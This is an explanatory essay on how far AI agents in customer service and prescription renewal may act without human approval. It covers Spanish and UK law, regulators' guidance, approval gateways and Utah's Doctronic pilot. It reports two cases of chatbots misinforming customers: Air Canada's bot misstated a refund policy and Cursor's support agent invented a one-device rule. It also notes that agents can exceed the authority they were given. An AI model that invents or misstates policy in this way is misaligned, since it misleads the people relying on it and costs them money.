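Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. In general, a company may now automate significant decisions if it tells people about the decisions, lets them comment on and contest them, and provides human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, are still more tightly restricted.

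The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still apply if an employee clicks "approve" without looking. But the rules are now easier to satisfy, which gives a British company less reason than a French one to present an automated decision as a human one.

The EU may make a similar but smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in the same Digital Omnibus package that has since changed the AI Act, but the GDPR part is still a proposal. One amendment would make clear that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would matter a good deal for agents, since a person could make nearly any customer-service decision.

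Member states seem to have had little interest in the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups, found in March that the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, had dropped them. The Council settled its position on the whole proposal on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament should have its position in February. Talks between the institutions can't start until then, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. For now, the old Article 22 still applies, as interpreted in SCHUFA.

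### The right to reach a person

Some laws don't regulate the agent's decisions but guarantee the customer a way out of the conversation with it. Spain's Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, is among the most specific. According to the text in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), the official gazette, it covers companies of any size that provide basic services such as water, energy, passenger transport and post. It also covers other consumer businesses above a certain size, for example those with at least 250 employees. Companies have twelve months to adapt, which the Spanish law firm Monlex (2026) calculates as ending on 28 December 2026.

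The law bans answering machines and similar tools as the only form of customer service. A company that uses a chatbot must let the customer ask for a person at any point in the conversation. That person has to answer in real time and identify themselves. The company must meet 95% of these requests in under three minutes "on average", which leaves it unclear whether a single four-minute wait counts against the company. A customer who is unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor, and the company may not hang up because the queue is long.

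Other clauses also affect agents. A company that rejects a complaint must give precise reasons and may not send a generic reply. It must answer billing complaints within five days. The company also bears the burden of proving that it complied, so it needs records of when each customer asked for a person and when the customer reached one.

In Spain, an AI agent may refuse a refund without prior human review, as long as the customer can then reach a person. How much that helps depends on what that person is able to do. The law requires suitable training, but Article 8, which creates the right to reach a person, doesn't require that the employee be able to overturn the agent's refusal, so the customer may reach someone who can only repeat it.

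Banks and telephone companies follow their own sectors' rules first. The same law amended the telecoms rules so that operators may use automatic answering but must guarantee personal attention "in the last instance". Customers have no right to a supervisor. The guarantee of personal attention is weaker than a right to leave the chatbot at any moment.

The United States has no general equivalent. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it never completed the rule. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose when they use AI in customer service and to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes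 it.

### What financial regulators have said about agents

Finance has more rules than retail, but its regulators have mostly applied existing duties to agents instead of listing the actions that need approval.

FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokerage firms, listed risks of AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. They include agents acting without human validation and approval, agents exceeding the authority the user meant to give them, and chains of reasoning too complicated to trace afterwards. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. Firms are bound by FINRA's ordinary supervision rules, not by these suggestions.

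Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write rules specifically for AI. It relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance, including agents that act for the customer. If a customer used such an agent to seek a refund, the company's software would be negotiating with the customer's.

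In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly cover AI agents. An institution would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it, then apply stronger controls to the uses with higher ratings. A chatbot that explains card fees and an agent that freezes cards would get different controls even if they ran on the same model.

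IMDA's framework for agentic AI, also from Singapore, is voluntary and applies to companies in any sector. Besides the approval thresholds described earlier, it recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before deployment, make particular people accountable for it, build technical controls, and tell users what it can do. It also recommends training the people who approve actions and auditing whether their oversight still works. The audits are the most useful recommendation because few of the laws above require them.

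### When an answer is enough to do damage

These schemes all focus on decisions and transactions, but an agent with no tools can still cost a company money just by answering a question, as the chatbot did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Civil Resolution Tribunal case.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket being issued. But its words "bereavement fares" linked to a page where the airline stated that the policy did not apply once travel was complete. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare was about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on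 late claims.

Moffatt booked both flights at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Moffatt and the airline then exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, and an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline did not pay but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

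Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a site is more accurate than another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

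Rivers found negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed its customer reasonable care to be accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on a wrong answer. He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02 in Canadian dollars. (His working contains two slips of $10, both in the airline's favour. Correct addition gives damages of $670.88.)

The case is small, since the tribunal's limit for such claims is $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. Business Law Today notes that the ruling isn't a court decision, but still treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. The tribunal applied ordinary negligence law, though, and it would be surprising if a higher court let a company deny responsibility for its own website.

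In April 2025, an AI support agent for the code editor Cursor told a user about a policy that did not exist. Some users were being logged out whenever they switched computers, and one emailed support. The agent, signing as "Sam", replied that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. The user posted the reply on Reddit, where others took it for a real change of terms and announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, apologised, wrote that the company had no such policy, and traced the logouts to a change meant to make login sessions more secure. Cursor refunded the user and began labelling support emails written by AI.

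Air Canada's chatbot promised too much, and Cursor's invented a restriction. Human review of every reply that offers money would have caught the first error but not the second. A company that sorts risks only by listing its agents' tools would have flagged neither agent.

Reviewing every answer is rarely worth the money. The reviewer in the earlier refund example costs $3 a case and catches 60% of errors. Ignoring the exchange rate, having that reviewer check answers before they are sent would save money only if more than about one answer in 160 led to a loss the size of Air Canada's. A cheaper control is to limit what the agent may say about refunds, fees and account rules. It could quote the published policy and link to it, and pass the customer to a person if the policy doesn't cover the question. That would probably have prevented Air Canada's loss, because the correct rule was one click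 away. In Cursor's case it would have worked only if the agent had recognised that no published rule explained the logouts.

### How companies set permissions

The simplest permission is a list of the tools an agent may use. An agent that answers delivery questions can have order lookup but no refund tool, so no conversation can make it pay anyone. Further limits can control how the agent uses each tool, by capping the amount, fixing where money can go, or requiring an identity check first.

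Where these limits are set matters. If a company writes "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread the line or a customer may talk it into an exception. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, recommends putting the rules in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The agent can still request a $1,000 refund, but the gateway blocks it.

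AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three tiers:

- **Autonomous:** low-risk, reversible actions go ahead.
- **Notify:** medium-risk actions go ahead and an operator learns of them.
- **Approve:** high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person.

A request for approval should include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the case. Software should filter out actions that break policy before they reach the queue, so that reviewers spend their time on ambiguous ones. The company should log who decided, why and when. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to a second reviewer or the system should fall back to a safe default. This advice comes from a company that sells the tools involved, so it shows what companies can build but isn't evidence of how many have done so.

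The middle tier, in which an operator learns of the agent's actions, looks the weakest for customer service. At a company with 5,000 address changes a day, those notices would form a list that nobody reads. Notifying the customer would do more good, because the customer knows whether they have moved.

Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, sketches a similar design with six levels. He heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and offers the design as a draft for discussion. At his third level, the agent decides alone within set boundaries, for example approving expenses of up to $1,000 and escalating anything larger. He suggests that a system might automatically switch to requiring approval for every action when monitoring finds something abnormal, which would suit a refund agent that suddenly starts paying out twice as much as usual. He also guesses, from conversations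 and industry surveys, that most organisations using agents don't formally classify the agents' autonomy or use technical controls to enforce its limits.

A company that lets an agent issue refunds without review needs to limit the total per customer and per day, as well as the amount of each refund. With only a $100 limit per refund, an agent that handles 2,000 requests a day could pay out $200,000 before anyone looks, and a customer who learns the limit could split one claim into several. If refunds normally total $4,000 a day, a daily cap of $6,000 would stop a malfunctioning agent within hours. The cap would also stop legitimate refunds after a faulty batch of kettles ships, but that is a reasonable time to involve a person anyway.

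### A refund, an address change and a closed account

Suppose an electricity supplier in Valencia gives one agent all three jobs. The figures are invented, and another company could reasonably choose different ones.

| Action | The agent acts alone if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a double payment | Both payments appear in the records, the amount is under €100, and the money returns to the card that paid | A person approves it |
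| Change the contact address | The customer enters a code sent to the phone number already on file | A person checks identity |
| Close the account at the customer's request | The customer passes the same check and confirms the date | A person calls the customer |
| Close the account on the company's initiative | Never | A person decides |

Ana writes that her supplier charged her €40 twice. The agent finds both payments and returns one, without review or notice to staff. If it has made a mistake, the supplier can add €40 to her next bill, so this refund is easier to reverse than a shop's. An employee reads a sample of refunds each morning, mainly to look for repeated errors. The sample should also include refusals. If the agent refuses Ana a refund, Spanish law entitles her to precise reasons and, if she asks, to deal with a person.

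A week later, someone using Ana's account asks to change her email and postal address. Whoever controls the email can reset the password and then request a refund as Ana. A scheme that ranks actions by amount would let the change through without review because no money moves. The agent sends a code to the phone number already on the account, makes the change, and notifies both the old and new email addresses with a link to undo it. For two weeks, the gateway also has a person review any request for a refund to a different card.

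If a customer changes address and asks for an additional or replacement card within about 30 days, American card issuers already have to verify the change, for instance by writing to the old address, before sending the card. Neither request is alarming alone, so a system that sets permissions for each action separately will miss the combination.

If Ana is closing her account because she is moving out, the agent can confirm her identity, agree a date and give her a couple of days to change her mind. If the account would instead be closed because the billing system shows €300 unpaid, and Ana says the meter reading is wrong, Article 22 probably applies, since losing her electricity would affect her significantly. The Spanish customer-service law also bars a supplier from suspending a continuing service over a matter the customer has formally disputed until it has given her a reasoned answer,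 with exceptions for safety and sector rules. The supplier should build that rule into the gateway, because software can check it and a tired reviewer may forget it.

Once the supplier has answered the complaint, the agent may assemble the file and propose closing Ana's account. The reviewer needs the meter readings, the payment history and her description of the dispute, and must be able to reject the proposal. If the reviewer doesn't respond within two days, the account stays open. Taking no action would be the wrong default for her refund request, because the company would keep her €40.

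## The case for a person approving every consequential action

In the Valencia example, the agent refunds Ana's €40 alone, but only a person may cut off her electricity. Several medical and consumer groups believe that an agent should make no prescribing decision alone, and that even a routine renewal needs a clinician's approval before it goes to the pharmacy. They have made this argument mostly against Utah's programme.

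On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the programme immediately. They wrote that each refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", with someone adjusting the dose, looking for side effects and new interactions, and checking that the drug still works. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), whose 163,000 members practise or study internal medicine, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until much better evidence exists. The American Medical Association has warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Public Citizen wants the broadest rule, and in a letter of 13 May it asked Utah to keep prescribing, diagnosis and treatment recommendations attributable to a licensed clinician "who meaningfully reviews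 patient-specific circumstances".

The state refused the board's request a day after the letter. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the state's licensing division and AI office wrote that several medical professionals had vetted the programme before launch. They reminded the board that its role is advisory and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. Their main reason for continuing the programme was that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so it was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

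That was a fair reason not to stop in April, but it hardly answers the board, because it relies on the review that the state plans to remove. For the later phases, the state offered sampled checks, automatic escalation and a promise not to move on until the agent had proved consistently safe.

Each side has also questioned the other's motives. The board wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to consult doctors, and the state replied that it had no interest in any company's finances. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, told the Associated Press that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors may well lose income to Doctronic if software takes over renewals, but these financial interests are weak evidence about whether the patient on lisinopril is safe.

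### A renewal as a chance to notice change

Speaking for himself, Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition, a complication of the drug or the need for a follow-up visit.

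If that is right, review can help a patient even when the agent has made no mistake. Suppose the man on lisinopril never started spironolactone, and his renewal is correct under every rule, but he asks for it three weeks late. A doctor who notices the date might ask why, and learn that he skips doses because the tablets make him cough.

The earlier sum leaves this benefit out. If *q* is the share of reviews that turn up something else worth knowing, and *b* is the average value of finding it early, prior review pays when

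*p* × *d* × *h* + *q* × *b* > *c*

Suppose the renewal agent improves until it errs once in 2,000 cases. With the other figures unchanged, catching errors is then worth $6 per review, less than the $15 cost. But if one review in 200 also uncovers a problem worth $2,000 to find early, the value per review rises to $16, which is more than the cost. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why some doctors are unimpressed by a low error rate.

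The benefit of human review can also build up over several renewals. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen, two lawyers and a physician, wrote about Utah in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They worry that refills with no defined end point may crowd out the conversations in which doctors and patients cut back on drugs, according to the extracts in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, a physician's blog post. A patient on nine drugs may be taking too many even if each renewal is defensible on its own.

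This argument assumes that doctors use renewals to check on the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy doubts that they do. It notes that in ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often approves requests from a queue with little attention to recent tests or changes, though it admits that national data on this are limited. It also cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. For them, a rule requiring a doctor's approval may mean no renewal at all. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that Doctronic's founders gave critics much the same reply, saying the comparison should be with what patients get now.

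But the AI office has accepted part of the doctors' argument for the riskier drugs. In its May memorandum, it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on three drugs that prevent blood clots would get a 30-day first supply, see a physician at about day 90, and then have a physician's review twice a year. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

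A clinic can schedule check-ups separately from prescription renewals. An appointment with time to talk will probably reveal more than four quick reviews of queued renewal requests, so the argument for human review supports regular contact with a clinician better than it supports a clinician's approval of every renewal. The schedule works only if the agent refuses to renew a prescription when the patient misses an appointment, and the patient may then go without the drug.

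### What a protocol leaves out

The doctors' groups also argue that a list of checks can't capture everything a clinician weighs. The American College of Physicians says a renewal may depend partly on adherence and changes in the patient's treatment goals. For example, the guidelines favour renewing blood pressure tablets for an 84-year-old woman whose blood pressure is well controlled. But her own doctor might lower the dose, knowing that she lives alone, has become unsteady and now cares more about not falling this winter than about preventing a stroke in ten years.

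Utah's AI office concedes that in urgent care a clinician can observe a patient's demeanour and form an overall impression that text messages don't directly reproduce. Gerke says in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems* that "clinicians need to be in the loop" because people's health changes all the time. She adds that including drugs with individualised doses would be dangerous.

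An agent built on a language model, though, can go beyond a checklist. It can ask open questions and follow up unexpected answers without the time pressure of other patients waiting. The state's page on the programme, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions anecdotal reports that the agent takes a more thorough medical history in some cases. These reports are weak evidence, but the opposing claim, that doctors use judgment no protocol contains, is hard to test at all. If two good doctors disagree about the 84-year-old, the disagreement could come from that kind of judgment or from inconsistency.

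The larger difficulty is that the argument supports review by a clinician who knows the patient, which Utah does not require. Doctronic's own physicians review the renewals, and most have presumably never met the patients. A reviewer who reads the agent's summary of the 84-year-old's answers won't learn that she is unsteady unless the agent asked about it. To get the benefit of a reviewer who knows the patient, Utah would have to send each request back to the original prescriber, and some patients use the service because they no longer have one.

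### Who answers for harm

The argument about responsibility is that when a treatment decision injures someone, an identifiable person should have to answer for it. This argument does not depend on doctors noticing more than software does.

Jaiswal and colleagues make this argument in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August 2026. They write that when a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the line of responsibility is short, with a named clinician, a licence, a board and a malpractice insurer. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which summarises the article, lists five parties to an automated renewal: the company that built the agent, a contracted physician who checked some earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient, who accepted the company's terms.

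Suppose the agent renews the man's lisinopril without review while he is also taking spironolactone, and he ends up in hospital with a dangerous potassium level. Doctronic can point out that the agent asked about new medicines and he didn't mention one. The contracted physician approved other people's renewals months ago and never saw his. The state permitted a trial but didn't treat anyone. The pharmacist filled what looked like a valid order, and could have missed the interaction if the man bought the spironolactone elsewhere. The man answered a chatbot's questions as well as he could remember. Some of these are good excuses, so he may find nobody to hold responsible.

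The approval has to come from a person because a licensing board can question a doctor about a decision and restrict or end the doctor's practice, in addition to an insurer paying a harmed patient's hospital bill or a company apologising. A doctor who could lose a livelihood has a reason to slow down over an odd request. Public Citizen says, "No AI system assumes professional ethical duties." Utah can cancel the whole programme, which would hurt Doctronic, but the state is unlikely to do so over one bad renewal because that would cut off every patient who relies on the service.

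The federal licensed-practitioner rule described earlier already has the effect of attaching a named person to each prescription. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen point out that breaking the rule counts as misbranding, which can bring civil or criminal penalties.

A patient also needs records to hold anyone to account. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, Doctronic's deal with Utah exempts it from the normal requirement to maintain medical records and give patients access to them. Without a record, the man on lisinopril may be unable to prove what the agent asked him. Public Citizen wants medical boards to require documentation of the information the system used, its recommendation and the clinician's response. This should be among the critics' cheapest demands to meet, since software can log a conversation at almost no cost.

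### Doctronic's terms of service

The company's own terms have given the critics some of their best material. In its May memorandum, the AI office objected to three provisions in section 8.2:

| Doctronic's term | Change the state sought |
|---|---|
| The company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Remove the clause and don't replace it |
| The service creates no doctor–patient relationship | Delete this for AI renewals |
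| Damages per claim are limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Don't apply the limit to claims over renewals in the programme |

The denial of a doctor–patient relationship matters because a malpractice claim usually depends on that relationship, which creates the doctor's duty of care. The damages cap is lower than it looks, because a renewal costs $4 and a patient would have to buy more than 50 in six months before the fees exceeded $200. The same section disclaims liability for harm from delayed care and from misinterpreting the service's output. The office also asked for comparable changes to related disclaimers elsewhere in the terms.

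Doctronic may not have made these changes by the end of August, when the article by Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages, and required individual arbitration. In individual arbitration, a patient brings a claim alone before a private arbitrator instead of a court.

Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, which it describes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* as the first AI malpractice policy of its kind. The state's agreement also preserves patients' legal remedies. But liability insurance generally pays only when the insured is liable, so the policy helps a patient much less if Doctronic's terms block the claim. A court might well refuse to enforce those terms. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, says that the courts haven't worked out liability in such cases, "mostly because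 they have not been asked to yet". An injured patient would have to pay for a lawyer to find out, and the case might end in arbitration without reaching a court.

Utah could fix most of these accountability problems without having a doctor approve every renewal. It could require Doctronic to accept liability for the agent's decisions, keep full records and drop the arbitration clause. The accountability argument is therefore very strong against Utah's current arrangement but weaker against one with these changes, although there would still be nobody who could lose a licence over a bad decision.

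That gap matters less in customer service. A shop assistant has no licence either, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* readily held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. Repayment almost fully remedies a wrong refund decision. A person who must listen and can be made to explain the decision is more useful to Ana, who faces disconnection over a disputed bill.

### When the approver takes the blame

Requiring a person's approval can also put the blame in the wrong place. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some human operators to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a collision to protect the driver. She argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the system by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected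 and left the pilots with a confusing situation they did not recover from. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their task.

A physician who approves 300 of an agent's prescription renewals in an afternoon is in a similar position. If one of the renewals injures a patient, the physician's name is on the approval. But the company chose what the summary contained and how many drafts went into the queue, and it may have chosen how the physician is paid. The patient has someone identifiable to blame, but blaming the physician does little to make the next renewal safer.

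For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States about healthcare agents between August and December 2025, including developers, physicians, researchers and a startup's chief executive. Nearly all said that current clinical systems need continuing human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". The chief executive said that society has no appropriate framework for letting something that is "sometimes wrong" operate where the stakes are high.

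Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe an "accountability vacuum" based on their interviews. Developers say their systems are only tools, the organisations deploying them point to the vendors' promises, and clinicians remain liable. The paper also cites legal work on a double bind in which physicians are responsible whether they follow a harmful recommendation or ignore a helpful one. One participant, a professor of biomedical engineering, said surgeons may distrust a tool because they are ultimately "on the hook".

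The sample was small and leaned towards technical people at universities and companies. The participant list describes only two of the 20 as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, and patients and regulators were underrepresented. The interviews also ended just before Utah's programme began, so the participants' view that no clinical system acts alone may already be out of date. The interviews are better evidence of how people in the field expect blame to be assigned than of how courts will assign it.

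Public Citizen warns of "rubber-stamp approval" and wants oversight to be "substantive, not symbolic", with records of when clinicians intervene, override the software or reject its output. The American College of Physicians insists that developers also answer for their models' performance. This version of the position is easier to defend but more expensive. A physician can fairly take responsibility for a renewal only with enough time to look into it and the freedom to refuse, and it is hard to see who would pay for that at $4 a renewal.

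### What would be enough to end prior review

The critics differ in how open they are to evidence. The American College of Physicians comes closest to specifying what evidence would be enough. It wants independent, peer-reviewed studies in varied real-world settings, with representative patients. The studies should look for medication errors, wrong approvals and refusals, clinically significant problems the agent misses, and worse results for underserved groups. The College says a high concordance rate alone does not establish safety. It opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" such evidence exists, which suggests it could accept them if the evidence were produced.

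But the college also requires "appropriate physician oversight", and elsewhere in its letter it objects to renewals without "contemporaneous physician review". It doesn't make clear whether the oversight must be a doctor's approval at the time or could be a regular audit. A good enough study could meet the condition only if an audit would do.

The licensing board asked for a suspension "pending further discussion" and offered to help find safe ways to use AI, but it didn't say what result would satisfy it. It also claimed that every refill requires a clinician's reassessment, which leaves little room for such a result. The American Medical Association, in its remark about checkboxes, didn't name one either. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, is more permissive than these groups. He told the Associated Press that he doesn't oppose AI prescribing but would hold it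 to standards as rigorous as those for doctors, and that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

Public Citizen complains about the lack of independent evidence, but its main principle would require a clinician's meaningful review of prescriptions however well the agent performed. One reason to prefer a fixed rule is the fear that limited exceptions will grow. Mello considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's programme low-risk, but she too warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first envisioned. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October Utah approved a separate programme in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review.

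A trial could in principle settle whether doctors who review renewals notice changes that an agent misses, and whether their judgment improves the outcome. It could assign some patients to reviewed renewals and others to unreviewed ones, then compare hospital admissions and missed diagnoses. It would not settle who is responsible when a patient is injured. An agent that errs once in 100,000 renewals will injure fewer people, but each of them will face the same five parties. Someone who holds the accountability view could therefore give up prior review in exchange for a change in the law, such as making the company liable for every harmful renewal whether or not it was careless. That person could consistently make this trade and still never accept a concordance rate as a substitute for review.

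## The case for starting with recommendations and widening autonomy in stages

Supporters of staged autonomy would end human review of an agent's work once the agent has built a good record under that review. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that a clinical system should gain autonomy only after evidence supports it. In their scheme, the software first flags problems, then makes recommendations that a person reviews, and may eventually act in a few defined situations under continued supervision. Utah has written a similar progression into its contracts with AI companies.

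The safety argument for this order makes five claims:

- A reviewer stops early errors before they harm anyone.
- Each review produces a labelled case, a record of what the agent proposed next to what a person decided.
- Failures that nobody predicted appear while the agent handles few cases.
- A clinic or company can widen permission for one kind of action and keep reviewing the rest.
- It can also take the permission back.

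In a small trial, the reviewer won't stop many errors. At the error and detection rates assumed earlier, a doctor who checks 250 renewals would encounter two or three mistakes and catch one or two. The company benefits more from what it learns. If one mistake shows that the agent never asks about drugs prescribed by other doctors, the company can add the question before the agent sees its next 10,000 patients.

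Small trials are also much better at revealing common failures than rare ones. A fault that affects one patient in 50 should turn up about five times in 250 renewals, but a fault that affects one in 5,000 will probably stay hidden. And a label records only what the doctor thought of the case, without showing what happened to the patient. (How far a run of good labels can justify ending review is the subject of a later section.)

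A company can withdraw an agent's permission to act alone by changing one setting in the gateway between the agent and its tools, but it then needs people to review each action before the agent takes it. If the company reassigned its reviewing doctors six months ago, it can't restore that review in an afternoon.

### What recommendations achieved in Nairobi

Recommendations can help by themselves, so starting with them doesn't have to delay the benefits of using AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) found this at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI model, to check the clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible safety problem that the clinician should look at before going on. The clinician can still keep the original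 plan, and the software can't prescribe anything.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with colleagues who didn't. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone.

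The raters worked from written records, so better note-taking may explain some of the difference. Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. OpenAI also helped run the study of its own model. PATH, a global health organisation, then organised a randomised trial at Penda to measure the effect on patients' health. Besides installing the tool, Penda had to coach its clinicians and encourage them to act on the warnings.

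The result is good evidence for giving advice to a clinician who is already with the patient. It is weaker evidence about a queue of drafted renewals, where the main aim is to save the doctor's time and a doctor who reads every draft saves only some of it. A clinic in Penda's position could stop at recommendations for years and still benefit, but a company that charges $4 a renewal probably couldn't.

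### How Doctronic's agent renews a prescription

Doctronic's contract with the state of Utah, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, took effect on 24 October 2025, when the last party signed. It describes each step the man on lisinopril would go through.

The patient opens a free account and verifies his identity through an outside service. Then he photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name matches his verified identity. It then searches Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, for a more recent version of the prescription. If his doctor has changed the dose since the pharmacy printed the label, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

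The agent then interviews him. It confirms how and why he takes the drug, and asks whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses, recent blood tests, symptoms, and everything else he takes, including supplements. The agent should learn about the spironolactone here if he remembers it. The Surescripts query might also reveal it, but the contract describes that query only as a way to find a newer prescription. Spironolactone is also on Doctronic's list, so the agent could in principle renew both drugs.

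The original list had 192 entries, from vitamin C and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It never included controlled drugs. The state has since removed flecainide, as its AI office proposed in May, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate. The agent may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose, and a patient can get only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician. The agent escalates to a physician if information conflicts or the case is complicated. The pharmacist is shown that the renewal came from an AI system, and either the pharmacist or the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

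The contract has three phases of review:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the renewal reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, the agent sends renewals itself and a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

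In the first two phases, physicians assess the agent's questions, its check for interactions, and its decision. Doctronic must also report how often physicians agree with the agent's refusals. This matters because a wrong refusal is otherwise easy to miss.

The contract doesn't set a deadline for the reviews in phase two. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board that they must happen "soon after" the agent issues the prescription. Whether that means a day or a month matters a great deal for the man on lisinopril, and the state could easily have set a deadline.

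A physician's name goes on every renewal, including those that no physician has read. But the state has promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber if they have no direct contact with the patient. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, sees this kind of protection as an advantage because clinicians can take part without risking their licences. But if the name is there so that a doctor has something at stake, the protection defeats much of its purpose.

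### Which 250, and for how long

Accounts of the first phase differ on what the 250 refers to. The signed contract counts 250 patients in total, while *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives 250 renewals for each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state changed the criteria, so each group of medications now advances once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within it. Moving to phase two also requires the office's approval.

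The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the office uses these classes as its groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances. This is an improvement, because renewals of allergy tablets no longer count as evidence about blood thinners. But the groups are still broad. "Cardiovascular" includes statins, lisinopril and spironolactone, so 250 renewals that were mostly statins would advance the whole group.

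It is less clear whether the pilot is still running. Its original 12-month term ended in October 2026. Under the contract, Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, at least 30 days before the term ended, and the office had to decide before the term expired. The office's FAQ, which already covers the pilots announced in October 2026, allows up to two extensions but records none for Doctronic. It lists Doctronic's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and says the office would have to decide on any continuation. If the office did not grant an extension, the agent lost its permission to authorise renewals.

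### Pass marks

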